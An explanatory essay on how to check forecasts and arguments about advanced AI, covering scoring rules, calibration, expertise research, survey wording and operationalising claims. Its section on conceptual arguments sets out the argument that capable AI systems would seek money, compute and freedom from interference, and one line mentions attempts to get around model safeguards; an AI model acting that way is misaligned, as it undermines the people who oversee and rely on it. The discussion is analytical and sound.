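# Checking and correcting forecasts and arguments about advanced AI

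## What there is to check, and the basic tools

Forecasts and arguments about advanced AI are claims about systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers, company heads, economists and philosophers make many such claims, for example that machines will do most paid work by a certain year, or that AI research will speed up sharply once AI systems do most of it. Many of the claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term that usually means a system able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Governments and investors act on these claims long before anyone learns whether they were true, so it is worth looking for ways to check them sooner.

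*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND Corporation review that language models mostly drafted and people then corrected. It points out that nobody can have a track record at predicting AGI, because AGI is a single event that had not happened when the review was written. A good deal can still be checked, though how much depends on the type of claim.

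### Five kinds of claim

The first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook (1995) contains a good example of a short-range forecast. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) treat this as an exception among attempts to forecast AI, most of which went badly. They suggest the chess forecast did better because chess had a widely accepted measure of performance, while most other forecasters had aimed at something like machine intelligence in general, for which no measure existed. Anyone who can look up the result can check whether a short-range forecast came true by its stated date, but a single success doesn't show whether the method was good or the forecasters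 were lucky.

We can't compare a forecast with the outcome until decades later if it looks that far ahead, but we can find some errors in it today. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had produced a median of 2060. Even in 2047, a single yes or no can hardly refute a probability of 50%. The 2023 survey also asked about the full automation of labour, and there the median was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap in one place to the economic deployment that full automation requires, and in another to the wording of the question. They also define high-level machine intelligence in two very different ways, as machines that outperform people at every task and as machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical person.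 Anyone with a copy of the questionnaire can check which definition the respondents were given. Until someone does, it is unclear what they were forecasting for 2047.

A scenario is a story with dates in it. The best-known recent one is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It begins with the AI systems of that spring and continues through rapid gains in ability to systems that automate AI research. Scenarios almost never come true in full. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about a 35% chance. So a scenario is not mistaken just because it departs from events at some point, unless its creators claimed greater accuracy for it. The errors to look for are a false statement about the present, a step that could not follow from the one before, or a pace that no known process could sustain. Finding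 these errors mostly takes specialists (a chip engineer for the steps about chips, for instance), but anyone can check a dated step once its date has passed.

Quantitative models come with numbers that a reader can change. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as some biological yardstick, typically the human brain, and its median date for AGI was around 2050. Such a model can be wrong in at least three ways. The code may contain a mistake, which anyone with the file can find by checking it carefully. An input may be wrong. Neuroscientists or hardware economists would have to check that, which is hard because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. Or the model may be wrong to assume that a system with as much computation as a brain will be as capable as a person, and recalculating won't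 reveal that. According to Sarma and colleagues, independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models of this kind or look for coding errors in them. If that is right, even easily found mistakes may remain.

Finally, there are conceptual arguments. One of the most discussed is that capable AI systems would seek power. In its simplest form, the argument is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system that competently pursues almost any goal will try to get them. Such an argument can fail because of a false premise, a word that changes its meaning partway through, or a conclusion stronger than the premises support. For example, to conclude that a system will go after resources because they would help it, we also need a premise about how it chooses. In principle any careful reader can find such an error,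 but it is hard to get other careful readers to agree that it is one.

### Conceptual questions

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question "conceptual" if nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no method for settling it is widely accepted, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

Each property excludes some questions. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem about prime numbers) is true, but mathematicians agree on what a proof would look like, so the question is not conceptual. Whether some chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question either, because answering it requires data. The requirement that debate should help excludes hopeless questions, such as whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on the day he died. Conceptual questions include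 most of ethics, free will, and whether a given AI system is conscious.

Many questions are partly empirical and partly conceptual, as Cooper and colleagues observe, and the power-seeking argument seems to raise questions of both kinds. Whether a particular system grabs resources in a particular test is an empirical question. Two others are at least partly conceptual: whether such behaviour amounts to seeking power in the sense the argument needs, and whether reasoning about idealised agents applies to trained neural networks.

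When there is no known answer to compare with, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* proposes judging the arguments and leaving the conclusions open for now. One of its examples is a short text that tries to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look purely descriptive. One critique faults the first premise because it already contains an "ought". Three of the researchers rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The premise only reports a belief, and someone can report a moral belief without holding one. Another critique faults the second premise because calling a moral belief true is itself a moral claim. This critique got 0.95, 1 and 1.

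The raters could agree on which objection works without agreeing on whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the example is clear-cut and the raters are colleagues who have discussed many such cases. Agreement was also weaker on a critique of an argument for approval voting, where four raters scored the strength of the objection anywhere from 0.55 to 0.94. Cooper and colleagues observe more broadly that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

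### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts can be checked much more exactly when their questions resolve, meaning that rules stated in advance settle the outcome. One check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated at 70%, for example, if about 70% of the events they gave that probability happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, which is poor calibration.

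The comparison needs a fair number of forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance each will see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time.

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and the same short paper introduced the score that now bears his name. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. Then average over all the questions:

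$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability for question $i$ and $x_i$ is the outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 on every question by always saying 0.5. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so on yes-or-no questions his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones here. Both versions are in use, so a Brier score is hard to interpret unless the scale is stated.

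Why square the difference? The reason has to do with honesty. Brier had noticed that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to work out the weather, and so might put down something they did not believe. He wanted a score that nobody could play in this way. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but states $q$. By her own lights, her expected score is

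$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster can't change $p(1-p)$, which reflects how uncertain she is. The other term is zero when she states what she believes and positive otherwise. If she believes 0.8, saying 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16. Rounding up to 1 gives 0.20 and retreating to 0.5 gives 0.25, both of which are worse. A score with this property is called "strictly proper", the term used in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013).

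It is easy to pick a score that doesn't reward honest forecasts. If the score is the plain distance between probability and outcome, without the squaring, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 expects to score 0.32 if she says 0.8 but only 0.20 if she says 1. Lower scores are better, so forecasters would do best to exaggerate every time. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the lowest expected score. Someone who cares only about coming first among several hundred competitors may still do better by exaggerating.

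### Calibrated and uninformative

Calibration alone is a weak test. If it rains on 60 of 200 days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Suppose a colleague says 90% on 50 of those days, and it rains on 45 of them, then says 10% on the other 150, and it rains on 15. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.09 and hers is 0.21, where lower is better.

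The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take such scores apart:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by stating the overall frequency every time, which is 0.21 in the example. Reliability measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so, confusingly, lower is better. It is zero for both forecasters. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates occasions when the event is likely from those when it is not. Hers is zero and his is 0.12, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses more descriptive names, calling reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination ability". *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes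 the aim as forecasts that are "as sharp as possible subject to calibration", where a sharp forecast is a confident one.

Brier had made much the same point with ten real forecasts, three of which were for occasions when it rained. On his doubled scale, the forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

The decomposition also shows why a Brier score means little without a benchmark. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who says 5% to everything scores 0.0475. A forecaster who scores 0.06 on that list has done worse than someone who knew only the overall frequency, even though 0.06 is much better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. This matters for AI questions of the form "will such a thing happen by December?", because good scores are easy to get when nearly all the questions on a list resolve the same way. For the same reason,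 you can't rank two people by their Brier scores if they answered different questions.

The US intelligence community used Brier's rule to judge a series of forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, and "superforecasters" were the most accurate 2% of volunteers each year on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). The questions typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. One asked whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. The superforecasters were therefore identified by their accuracy on short-range questions.

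### The order of the checks

Weather forecasters now appear to be particularly well calibrated. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links good calibration to how often people get feedback on their predictions and what kind they get. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. Most people who make claims about advanced AI get nothing comparable, so we start with how slow or missing feedback affects reasoning. The first check is to rewrite a claim so that events can settle it. Claims whose dates have passed, including some from *AI 2027*, can then be scored, while those whose dates are decades away need indirect tests. Models such as biological anchors need their inputs and structure audited, and arguments such as the one about power-seeking need their steps reviewed. We then cover how to organise critics, how far AI systems can help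 with checking, and how to keep corrections from being forgotten.

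## How slow or missing feedback affects reasoning

### When experience produces skill

People who make claims about advanced AI rarely find out whether they were right. Psychologists have studied how this affects judgement in other lines of work. The best-known account is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career studying intuitions that go wrong and Klein had spent much of his studying experts with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders. But they largely agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition.

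People's intuitions are reliable only if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers lack reliable cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved.

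As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain this by saying that people tend to feel confident when their information is coherent, whether or not it is reliable. That is a worry for detailed scenarios and long arguments, because their authors work hard to make them coherent.

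AI forecasting only partly meets the first condition. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a robust signal and predictions of a specific date for AGI as a weak one. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is impossible. Their example is the twentieth century, which would have gone very differently had Hitler, Stalin and Mao been born girls. The arrival of AGI depends on politics and investment as well as hardware, so it is probably harder to predict than computing power, though perhaps easier than the course of a century.

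AGI forecasting meets the second condition less well than the first. Forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to practise on, and someone who predicts AGI in 2040 has to wait until then to learn much about the forecast's accuracy.

Philosophers who write about AI can't learn from outcomes when their questions are conceptual, since nobody has access to the answers. Their feedback comes from other philosophers. A colleague can point out an invalid step within minutes, and a philosopher who hears such objections for years presumably gets better at avoiding these errors. But when a premise merely seems plausible to her, she can't learn from later events whether impressions like this tend to be right.

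Kahneman and Klein's theory is about intuitions, meaning judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning, so it applies less directly to AI forecasters who build models and philosophers who write their premises down. Other people can check these explicit steps without waiting for the outcome. But forecasters still have to choose a model's inputs, and philosophers have to decide which premises to accept, often based on what seems plausible.

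### Kind and wicked environments

A doctor in early twentieth-century New York was known for diagnosing typhoid very early. He would feel patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and predict that they would develop typhoid. His predictions always came true because he was infecting the patients himself.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce what he called "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a "kind" environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two match apart from random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a manager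 who hires only people with high test scores never finds out how the rejected candidates would have performed, no matter how many people he hires this way.

A forecaster who practises on AI questions that resolve within a year has a similar problem when forecasting 2050, because the practice leaves out questions that take longer to resolve. Long-range questions also give distorted feedback before their deadlines. A claim that AI will do X by 2040 can come true before then, but it can hardly fail. Events can refute a claim that AI will never do X, but they can't confirm it. The claims that resolve early will therefore make people who expected fast progress look good, even if most of the outstanding claims eventually go against them.

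Changing environments are usually wicked too, though Hogarth and colleagues allow an exception when people can learn the pattern of change, as with the seasons. Forecasters who extend a trend line rely on this exception. Extending the trend worked for chess ratings up to 1997. It is less clear that it will work if AI systems take over much of AI research, because that would change the process that produced the past data.

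In philosophy, what persuades colleagues can differ from what is true. The two presumably overlap, since debate would otherwise have little point, but we can't measure how much without knowing the answers to the philosophical questions being debated.

### Which professions develop expertise

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, tried to explain why some researchers reported that experts were very good and others that they were poor. He argued that the researchers had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied decision-making had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists had mostly looked at fields like physics. Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and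 intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and poorly at others. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is found in most professions.

According to Shanteau, experts do better when the thing they are judging doesn't change, the task repeats, they can break it into parts, and they get feedback. Forecasting AGI meets few of these conditions. A forecaster can break the question into parts, but the technology keeps changing, AGI's arrival is a one-off event, and much depends on how companies and governments behave. AI philosophy seems to do a bit better than one might expect, since a written argument doesn't change, similar arguments recur, and readers can examine each step, but it lacks feedback on its conclusions.

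Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of mechanical rules, such as statistical formulas. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. But building such a rule requires a body of similar past cases with a reliable record of what happened. No such record exists for AGI, so the lack of feedback also rules out the usual substitute for expert judgement.

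According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have come to agree since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making exists but develops only under certain conditions. This leaves open whether better feedback could improve decisions in professions that now make them poorly.

### Experiments on training and feedback

The best evidence that people can forecast world politics with skill comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Tetlock and his co-authors analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, whereas if the differences had been luck, we would expect the ranking to change as new questions came in. So world politics seems regular enough for people to forecast it with skill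 when questions resolve within months, even if Kahneman and Klein are right about the long term. The participants were volunteers with above-average intelligence and political knowledge, so the result doesn't show how ordinary analysts would have done.

The tournaments also included an experiment on training, described in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not, and those who returned the next year stayed in the same group. The training took no more than an hour. Its lessons included starting from how often similar events had happened, averaging independent estimates, and revising forecasts in proportion to the strength of new evidence. Each year the researchers offered between 100 and 150 questions, and the analysis included people who attempted more than 30. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores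 were 6 to 11% better than the control group's, a modest gain for so little training. A score of 0.20, for example, would fall to between about 0.18 and 0.19. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, an analysis of the first two years by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, found that working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also helped.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of feedback, because forecasters in both groups could see their scores and rank. The 6 to 11% gain came on top of whatever the feedback contributed. Forecasters who answered more questions also tended to be more accurate, but they chose how many to answer, and the more motivated ones may have been better to begin with.

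In a laboratory experiment published in 1980 by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. Most improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. After reviewing this and similar work, *Developing expert political judgment* concludes that people need feedback to improve but that feedback alone is probably not enough.

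None of this shows whether training or feedback helps with questions about 2045. Nobody has tested it, and a test would take about 20 years. One part of the training, comparing a question with similar past events, also transfers badly because it is hard to say which past events are similar to the arrival of AGI. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small panel of experts what research on forecasting AI should prioritise, the panel placed ways to validate partly unresolved forecasts near the top.

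### How many results it takes

Even when results arrive, we need many of them to learn much about a forecaster. Suppose Ann and Bob often say they are 90% sure of a claim. Those claims come true 90% of the time for Ann but only 75% for Bob. How many resolved claims would we need to tell that Bob is overconfident?

Say we accept a 5% chance of wrongly accusing someone like Ann, and want an 80% chance of catching someone like Bob. If $p_0 = 0.9$ and $p_1 = 0.75$, the standard approximation gives

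$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.494 + 0.364}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 33$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 33 claims, we would become suspicious after seven failures. Ann has about a 4% chance of at least seven failures, and Bob has about a 75% chance. Bob's chance is below 80% because the approximation is slightly optimistic, and an exact calculation shows that we need 40 claims to reach 80%. We would need far more claims to detect a smaller difference, about 250 if Bob were right 85% of the time.

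A tournament with more than 100 questions a year can supply 33 resolved 90% forecasts fairly quickly. Someone who makes four 90% claims about AI each year needs a little over eight years to reach that number if every claim resolves within the year, and more than 18 years if each takes ten years to resolve.

All this assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about AI often aren't. One strong new model may settle five benchmark questions on the same day. If the questions come in groups of five, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the 33 grows to about 73. The problem is worse if something affects every question, such as the general pace of progress. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of outcomes, a thousand questions provide no more information about a forecaster's success rate than about ten independent ones. A forecaster who expected rapid progress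 and did well in a year of rapid progress may have been right only about the general pace.

### How errors survive

While the results are out, mistakes can survive in several ways, and the evidence for some of these is much better than for others.

Vague claims are easy to reinterpret after the event. If someone says AI will transform medicine within a decade, she and her critics can probably both claim later that events proved them right. If she had set no deadline, she could also say she was merely early. Tetlock's earlier studies of political experts measured this kind of reply, along with the reply that the forecast had nearly come true.

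Psychologists have also measured hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one knew it would happen. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, and later to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. *Developing expert political judgment* cites research suggesting that intelligence alone doesn't prevent this. Writing a forecast down protects against misremembering it, but the forecaster can still reinterpret a vague one.

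Errors can also carry over from one piece of work to the next. One researcher's rough guess about the brain's computation may become an input to someone else's timeline model, and a third person may then use the model's median as a premise in a policy argument. In engineering, if the first result were wrong, someone would probably have found out by trying to use it. This account of how errors spread is plausible, but it is supported more by argument than by measurement.

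When people defer to each other, agreement among many of them may reflect the evidence of only a few. Suppose people say in turn whether some claim is true, and each has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three. If the first two say "true", the third should say so too, even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The same goes for everyone after her, so their answers add no information. Economists call this an information cascade. If people break ties by going with their own evidence, a large group will settle on the wrong answer about 20% of the time, and adding more people won't help. If a hundred people answered independently, the majority would almost never be wrong.

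Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a version of this game in the laboratory in 1997, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. This happened even though the players acted sensibly, because they announced their conclusions without sharing their evidence.

It is much harder to say how much of the agreement about AI comes from deference. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues treat this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. This warning seems to undercut their point about independence. If the survey respondents have read the models and the traders have read both, their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings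 would be. It would help if surveys asked people what they thought before they heard others' views, but few do.

Finally, a like-minded audience may select for arguments it enjoys. It is well established that people judge evidence more favourably when it agrees with them. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies with opposite results, and each side thought the study that agreed with it was better. It seems plausible that readers then share and build on the arguments they like, so that after some years a community has many congenial arguments and few good objections, but the support for this is mostly argument rather than evidence. The same process would apply as much to communities of AI sceptics as to communities of people who worry about AI, so we can't use it to work out which of them is wrong.

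### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even clear feedback can mislead when people act on a forecast and so affect the outcome. Forecasters call this reflexivity, and the typhoid doctor's predictions were an extreme case of it. Moore's law began as an observation about how the number of transistors on a chip grows over time. Chip companies then planned around it, and their industry association used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps. Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. The law's long success therefore partly reflects how the industry coordinated, and is only partly evidence that extending trend lines is a good way to forecast.

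Reflexivity can also make a good forecast miss. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance that someone will use AI to shut down a power grid by 2029. Grid operators read the forecast and spend heavily on security, and no attack succeeds. Her Brier score on this question is 0.16, the same as if everyone had ignored her and no attack had succeeded anyway. But 40% may have been a good estimate of the risk if nobody had acted on the forecast, and the forecast may have helped prevent an attack, as she hoped.

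Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim afterwards that it led people to prevent the harm. The claim is more convincing if the forecaster stated the forecast's assumptions in advance, for example that security spending would stay roughly the same. If spending then doubles, that assumption was wrong, and we should leave the forecast unscored instead of counting it as a success. We can also look for evidence that the warning had the claimed effect, such as operators citing it when they raised their budgets, or attempted attacks that the new defences stopped.

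Sarma and colleagues suggest that optimistic AGI forecasts may speed up AI development by attracting money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment. This is plausible, but they don't measure either effect, and the size surely varies a lot from one forecast to another. A famous scenario might influence a government, while a private forecast of next month's benchmark score is unlikely to influence anything.

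### Where AI work does get fast feedback

Some kinds of AI work do provide timely feedback. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code passes its tests. Someone who tries to get around a model's safeguards can usually see at once whether the attack worked. Researchers can use regularities known as scaling laws to predict a large model's performance from the results of smaller ones, then check the prediction when training ends. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores can be checked next year. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, people who do this kind of work for long enough can become skilled at it, and we have some reason to trust their judgement about it.

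Even quick feedback may cover less than people think. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI coding tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the mistake is still instructive. The developers could see right away whether their code ran, but not how long the same task would have taken without the tools, so they had no good way to notice their mistake.

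It is harder to tell how far skill at forecasting questions that resolve quickly carries over to those that resolve slowly. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a financial analyst who can judge whether a company will do well but not whether its shares are underpriced. The two questions sound alike, and the analyst may feel equally confident about both. Similarly, an engineer's excellent record of predicting training runs doesn't show that she can make good long-range forecasts about AI. Superforecasters know more than she does about forecasting in general but less about AI, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more on AGI. Finding out would require comparing both groups on long-range AI questions that have resolved, and there are very few of those.

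## Turning a claim into one that can be checked

People could reinterpret the claim that AI will soon do AI research by itself to fit almost any outcome. To operationalise a claim is to replace it with one that has defined terms, a deadline, a measure, an agreed source for the figures and a rule for settling it, including in doubtful cases. The forecaster then registers the forecast before the event.

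### One loose claim, step by step

The hardest part of this claim to define is "by itself". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a scale of six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates that over 90% of its AI research and development is at AL3 or above, but AL3 means only that "AI collaborates". If collaborating is enough, the claim has already come true at Anthropic. We could instead require AL5, defined to mean that people may set goals and budgets and may stop the work, but may not choose experiments, write code or interpret results.

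This sort of gap is easy to leave. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments adopt concrete triggers for rethinking their plans. One of their examples is the point at which AI systems have "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Given Anthropic's figure, officials could disagree about whether the company has already passed this point or is nowhere near it.

"Soon" can become "by the end of 2028". The question also needs a later cut-off for evidence, because a company may take months to report what happened in December.

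Most of the possible measures are bad. One is the share of code that AI systems write. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026, so a question with a threshold of 90% would resolve "yes" at once, even though writing code is only part of research. Another is the amount of work that AI agents do. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but this ratio would also rise if the agents became more wasteful.

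Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, give cleaner numbers. In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* considers this benchmark a useful indicator of whether AI systems can help improve AI. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that success on benchmarks may not make real work more productive. It also reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

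The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has a more relevant milestone for coding. It is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. But companies don't face this choice, so someone would have to guess which they would prefer.

For our claim, the share of research done at AL5 seems the least bad measure, with half as the threshold. We also have to say how we calculate that share. Counting tasks would give a one-minute fix the same weight as a month-long project, so we can weight each task by the hours a skilled person would need for it.

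The data will have to come from the companies, since outsiders can't see most of the work. But a company may want to impress investors or reassure regulators, so we can require that an outside evaluator with access to the work confirm the estimate.

If no company publishes an estimate, the question could resolve "no" or be declared void, and the choice can change the forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will do half the research by the deadline. She expects a confirmed estimate to appear in 60% of the cases where they do and 30% of the cases where they don't, because companies like to announce milestones. If a missing estimate means "no", she should forecast $0.3 \times 0.6 = 18\%$. If it makes the question void, she should forecast the chance of a "yes" given that an estimate appears, which is $0.18/(0.18 + 0.7 \times 0.3) \approx 46\%$,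 even though her view of AI is the same. We might choose "void" so that the forecast depends less on whether companies publish estimates, but anyone who quotes the 46% should know that the question is void without one.

The claim now looks like this:

> In any three-month period between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will AI systems operating at level AL5 do at least half of the AI research and development at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind? People may set goals and budgets and stop the work, but may not choose experiments, write code or interpret results. Work is weighted by the hours a skilled person would need for it. The answer is based on company estimates that an outside evaluator with access to the work has confirmed by 30 June 2029, using the midpoint of any range. If there is no such estimate, the question is void. Three judges, chosen in advance, decide any remaining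 dispute by majority.

It helps to try the rules on today's facts and on a few invented futures before registering the question. If AI systems did all the work but a person approved each result, the judges would have to decide whether approving counts as interpreting, so the wording should make that clear. If a start-up with 40 employees automated its research first, the question would resolve "no", and the person who made the original claim might reasonably feel cheated.

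The forecaster then publishes the wording and her probability somewhere that records the date and keeps earlier versions. She should do this for all her forecasts, because if she writes down 20 privately and publishes only the five that came true, the record won't show how often she is right.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has produced some of the best evidence on wording. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. To get these dates, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. People often mistakenly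 call the dates medians of the answers.

The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence in terms of every task, rather than most professions. That definition and the one for full automation both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The wording therefore doesn't fit the explanation that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment, though Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have misread the definition as requiring it.

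The gap is strange because occupations seem to be made up of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so it is unlikely that the gap arose because the two groups had different views about AI. They don't know what caused it, but the questions differed in other ways. Only the people who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people who forecast occupations first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

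A smaller change in the question also moved the dates a long way. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with a settled view should describe the same probability curve either way. But for high-level machine intelligence, respondents given fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weighted them equally, which put the 50% point at 2047.

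How the answers are combined also matters. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski pooled the forecasts for tasks and occupations and took medians instead of averages, which gave a 50% date of 2073.

The survey has had one later edition, with 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

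| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

News reports tend to lead with the change from one survey to the next. Between 2023 and 2024, the forecast date for tasks moved by five years, less than a tenth of the gap between the two questions' forecast dates.

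Wording doesn't always matter this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is reassuring, but people tend to give round numbers, which can hide small differences between medians. Survey designers can't easily tell in advance which questions will be sensitive to wording, so the safest approach is to give different versions to random groups and report all the results.

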